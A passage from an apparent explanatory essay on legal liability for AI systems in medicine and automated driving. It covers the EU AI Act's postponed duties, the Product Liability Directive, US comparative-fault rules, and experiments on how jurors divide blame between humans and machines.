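Local retraining, as with Epic's second sepsis model, is harder to classify. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan when it first assessed the system. A hospital probably remains a deployer if the provider planned for local training, but it may become a provider if it adds its own inputs or lowers the age limit.

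### When the duties start to apply

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | New starting date |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed purposes, such as face searches, credit scoring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
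| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The two main reasons lawmakers gave were late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the high-risk standards, on quality management, in October 2026.

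Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A manufacturer that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the starting date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption also covers the organisations that use the system. If a manufacturer first sold a diagnostic system in 2027, a private hospital could buy it in 2030 and neither of them would have these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

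The same amendments weakened a rule that covers all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A law firm that offers its staff a course may therefore comply with the rule even if they still mistake a chatbot for a search engine.

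### Paying for defective software

The AI Act does not provide compensation. An injured person in Europe who wants money from a manufacturer will rely on the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers products that companies place on the market or first put into use after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). A 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

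Liability under the Directive does not depend on fault. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. This makes Matthias's responsibility gap much less of a problem for compensation. Under the Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, manufacturers remain liable for harm from a product even though it may learn to behave in unexpected ways. The recitals appear in the text prepared for signature, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Their reasoning is about who should bear the risk of modern technology, and it leaves open whether anyone deserves blame.

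The Directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free software developed outside any business is exempt. Information is not a product, so a publisher is not liable under these rules for a mistake in an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's false medical advice counts as information or as a defect in the software. Like the e-book's mistake, the advice is text that someone reads and believes, but it comes from software that may have been unsafe to sell.

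#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its design, instructions and labelling, its ability to keep learning, and its "reasonably foreseeable use". According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the behaviour of a machine operator whose concentration lapses. Manufacturers therefore have to design for the slips and lapses that Reason described. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer cannot fix a defect by printing "weights in kilograms only" on page 90 of its manual.

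#### Control as a boundary

The Directive draws the system boundary according to the manufacturer's control. A digital service that a product needs to work counts as a component if the manufacturer supplies it or consents to its supply. The recitals give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. False traffic data is an input fault for the route-planning software, but in law it can be a defect in the navigation product. A manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, so a hospital's own laboratory database will often fall outside the boundary.

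A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control. It keeps control as long as it is able to supply updates, which most companies that sell AI to hospitals can do for years. If a hospital substantially modifies the product without the manufacturer's consent and then puts it into service, the hospital counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. If the original manufacturer consented to the modification, it remains liable.

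#### Proof

Injured people rarely know how a model works, so the Directive lets them ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once they have presented enough facts to make their claim plausible. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

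Another presumption covers technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, the injured person need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example and add that claimants need not explain how an AI system works internally to show this difficulty. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Under one of the two European laws, software is presumed defective if it lacks logs required by law, but the other, the AI Act, will not require logs in medical AI until August 2028. Until then, a patient would have to rely on a logging requirement in another law. The disclosure rule also applies only to the parties in the case, so if a family sues only the manufacturer and the hospital holds the records, national law decides whether the family can get them.

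### Four cases under the Directive

#### Training data

The asthma pattern in the pneumonia model gives the family a strong case. Patients are entitled to expect that software assessing their danger will not treat a dangerous illness as protective. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, but researchers have discussed this pattern in public for years. The court would presume that the defect caused the death, because a death at home is the kind of damage one would expect from a falsely low score. The hospital that supplied the old records is probably not liable as a manufacturer, because it supplied information.

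A patient would have more trouble making a claim under the Directive if she missed out on extra care because software predicted spending. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so she would have to prove that the missing care damaged her health.

#### Input data

In the blood-thinner case, the nurse who typed the weight in pounds is a third party, someone other than the manufacturer and the injured patient. Under the Directive, a court cannot reduce the manufacturer's liability on the ground that a third party also contributed to the harm. However the investigators divide the causes, the manufacturer owes the patient full compensation if the missing unit made the product defective, and nothing if the court finds that the screen was safe enough. A manufacturer that has to pay can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

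The Shapley shares for the patient with four faults in her care changed with the grouping of the parties, but under the Directive, a manufacturer whose defect caused the death would owe the family the whole loss under any grouping. The shares would matter only afterwards, when the manufacturer and the hospital argued over who should bear the cost. The manufacturer could still argue that its defect caused nothing, since the false oxygen reading would have produced the same score. National courts would have to decide whether to accept that argument or treat both faults as causes, as they might with two fires.

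#### Use error

The legal effect of a use error depends on whether the person who made it is the one injured. If a doctor runs a model before the blood results arrive and her patient is harmed, her error does not reduce what the manufacturer owes him, because she is a third party. Suppose instead that a man with diabetes uses an app that recommends insulin doses. He clicks past a warning that he has already taken his dose, takes another and collapses. If the app was defective, for instance because it showed the same warning every day, the manufacturer is liable, but a court may reduce or refuse compensation because the man was also at fault.

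Because the people hit by the car in *Benavides v. Tesla* had done nothing wrong, a court applying the European rule would have held Tesla liable for all $129 million of their losses, instead of a third, if it found the car defective. It would not have awarded punitive damages.

#### Misread output

If a doctor takes "low risk" to mean "safe at home", the patient's family can argue that the wording made the product defective, because the Directive counts a product's presentation among its characteristics. Tests in which other doctors misread the same screen would be good evidence.

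Robert Williams would probably get nothing from the software's manufacturer under the Directive, Europe's main law on defective AI. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Thirty hours in a cell would count only if it caused psychological harm that doctors recognise as an illness. The Directive also does not cover purely financial losses, such as a lawyer's fine for fabricated citations, so two of the best-known harms from misread outputs fall outside it.

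### The claim against the hospital

The Directive covers manufacturers and sellers. A patient who wants to sue the hospital for skipping a second examination, or for giving its doctors too little time, has to rely on national law and usually has to prove fault.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Courts would sometimes have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty caused an AI system's harmful output. A patient who showed that a hospital had ignored the instructions would not always have had to prove how that changed the score. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year.

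The withdrawal may steer claims towards manufacturers even where the hospital contributed more. A family's lawyer can sue the manufacturer, which is liable without fault, and rely on presumptions that help her case. If she sues the hospital, she must prove carelessness under ordinary rules. The manufacturer can pursue the hospital afterwards, but it would have the same difficulty proving carelessness.

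### Percentages of fault in American courts

Most American states use comparative fault, under which the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault and the injured person's own percentage reduces the award. In many states she recovers nothing if her share exceeds 50 per cent, while California allows recovery however large her share. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, keep an older rule under which any fault of her own normally defeats a negligence claim.

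What a defendant pays also depends on whether it owes only its own share or can be made to pay the other defendants' shares too, under a rule called joint and several liability. Suppose a patient enters her weight in pounds on a waiting-room tablet, and the dosing software harms her. Her loss is $1 million, and the jury finds the hospital 50 per cent at fault, the manufacturer 30 per cent and the patient 20 per cent.

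| Rule | She can recover | If the hospital cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault, each defendant pays its own share | $800,000 | $300,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability | $800,000 | $800,000, all from the manufacturer |
| Any fault by the patient defeats the claim | $0 | $0 |

California combines the first two rules. Defendants there are jointly liable for financial losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

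Where each defendant pays only its own share, a manufacturer saves money with every percentage point of responsibility it shifts to someone else, so it has a financial reason to draw the system boundary narrowly. The other party need not be in court. The jury in *Benavides* could still assign a share to the driver after he had settled. Under the European rule, blaming the operator would reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim only if it persuaded the court that the product had no defect or had not caused the harm.

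Whether software is a product is also less clear in America. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a family to proceed with product-liability claims over the design of Character.AI, a chatbot app. Other courts have treated software as a service, in which case the injured person generally has to prove negligence.

#### Doctors and other professionals

A doctor is negligent if she fails to show the care that a reasonably competent doctor would show in the same situation. Juries usually learn what that care involves from expert witnesses, who describe what the profession does, so the standard changes as practice changes. Ten years ago, no doctor was negligent for working without AI. If most radiologists come to use it, a radiologist who refuses may have to justify herself, just as a radiologist who refused to look at earlier scans would have to today.

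Following the software is not in itself a defence. If a patient is struggling to breathe and a doctor discharges him because the screen shows "low risk", she has probably fallen below the standard of care, however good the model is. In most states, the manufacturer of a medical product meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who is supposed to tell the patient what he needs to know. If the doctor misreads a clear warning, the patient may have a good claim against her but a weak one against the manufacturer for failure to warn. A claim that the product's design was defective is separate.

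#### The defence that the AI acted by itself

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain available, so a hospital can still argue that the software did not cause the death, that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that the manufacturer was more at fault. The law does not create liability where none existed, but it makes defendants argue about each other's conduct, as Medsker and Virmani wanted. Utah adopted a narrower rule in 2024 that prevents a business from excusing a breach of consumer-protection law by blaming generative AI.

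US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers over defects, which would bring American law closer to the European Directive.

### Blaming drivers and their cars

Jurors have a good deal of freedom in assigning percentages of blame, so it matters how ordinary people divide blame between a person and a machine. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Participants read about cars that had each killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver, who steered, and a second driver, who could take over. Either driver could be a person or a machine, so the researchers could compare how much blame each received for the same error.

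In some of the accidents, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver took over and steered into the pedestrian, so only the second driver erred. In the others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to take over, so both erred.

When only one driver of a shared-control car made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both erred, participants blamed the machine less, whether it was the main driver or the backup. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that national safety standards might regulate these cars better than a series of lawsuits.

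The result fits more recent experiments in which people shifted responsibility for a shared mistake from an AI towards its user. However, it is only a prediction about juries. Participants read a short story alone, heard no engineers explain what the company could have done differently, saw no internal emails and did not have to agree on a verdict. A person may also hesitate to blame a machine, which cannot feel guilty, but still be willing to make its manufacturer pay. The jury in *Benavides* gave the driver the larger share of responsibility, as the experiment would suggest, but it also awarded punitive damages against Tesla.

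### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

A 2025 experiment put people closer to a juror's position. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had about 1,300 American adults judge a radiologist being sued by a patient. Half read about a missed brain bleed and half about a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants were told about AI and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, with a "no" counting as siding with the patient.

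| What participants learned about AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the radiologist had rejected a correct AI finding, the share of participants who sided against her rose by 14 to 17 percentage points. When the AI had made the same error as she did, the share fell only slightly, and the drops, shown in the second row, could be due to chance.

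Unlike the radiologist, participants knew how the case had ended. If half of an AI's alarms are false, a radiologist who follows every one will send as many healthy people as sick ones for further tests. Rejecting some alarms is part of her job, and she will sometimes reject a true one. Bernstein and colleagues told some participants the AI's error rate, and those participants tended to be more lenient. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore do well to tell the jury the error rate, but can do so only if the manufacturer or the hospital has measured it.

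The result could also change how radiologists work, because a doctor who expects the AI's findings to appear in court has a reason to follow them even when she believes they are wrong. Wrong suggestions already often misled radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, and a legal incentive to agree with the AI could weaken oversight further.

An earlier experiment found a similar incentive. In 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI system and whose treatment had harmed a patient. The AI recommended either standard care or an unusual treatment, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting a recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting an unusual recommendation and giving standard care brought no similar benefit. A doctor who wanted only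 to avoid liability would therefore follow the AI's advice whenever it agreed with common practice.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had limited control over it takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

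One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light only showed whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the display was easy to misread.

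Elish's metaphor combines three claims: the operator had little control, people blamed her more than that control justified, and the blame shielded someone else. Awad and colleagues found some support for the second claim, because people blamed the machine less for the same error when a person had also erred. But the human drivers in their scenarios could have prevented the deaths, so the study does not show that people blame operators who had little control. When only the machine erred, participants blamed the machine, contrary to what a simple version of the metaphor would predict.

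The radiologist study is weaker support for Elish's concern. Participants judged only the radiologist and could not assign a share of the blame to the manufacturer or the hospital, so the results cannot show that blame moved from one party to another. Participants were hardest on her when the AI was right and she had seen its finding. Holding her responsible may be harsh, given how many false alarms she has to reject, but she is not being blamed for a machine's failure. The case in the second row of the table, where both the radiologist and the AI missed the problem, is closer to Elish's concern. Participants were about as hard on her in that case as if she had worked alone.

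The pattern can arise in real cases even when the operator is at fault. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television programme on her phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

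Vasquez could have prevented the death, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But her job was to watch for a rare event for hours, which people reliably fail at, and Uber had removed two of the protections against that failure. Prosecutors charged only her, but Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family, so the metaphor describes who was punished better than who paid.

The liability rule determines how much a crumple zone protects a company. Suppose a jury's leniency towards machines moves 10 percentage points of fault from a manufacturer to an operator, and the victim's loss is 1 million dollars. If each defendant pays only its own share, the manufacturer saves 100,000 dollars. Under the European Directive, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount if a defect in its product caused the harm, though it may recover more from the operator's employer afterwards.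 A bias against operators could also help the manufacturer in Europe by leading a judge to find that the product had no defect.

No experiment described here tests Elish's idea directly. A direct test would give mock jurors several versions of the same accident, varying only what the operator could have done. In one version she would have a working override and enough time to use it, and in another the controls would be locked away, as they were on the Las Vegas shuttle. The jurors would divide 100 per cent of the fault among the operator, her employer and the manufacturer. If the operator's share barely fell when she could not have stopped the accident, that would be strong evidence for a moral crumple zone.
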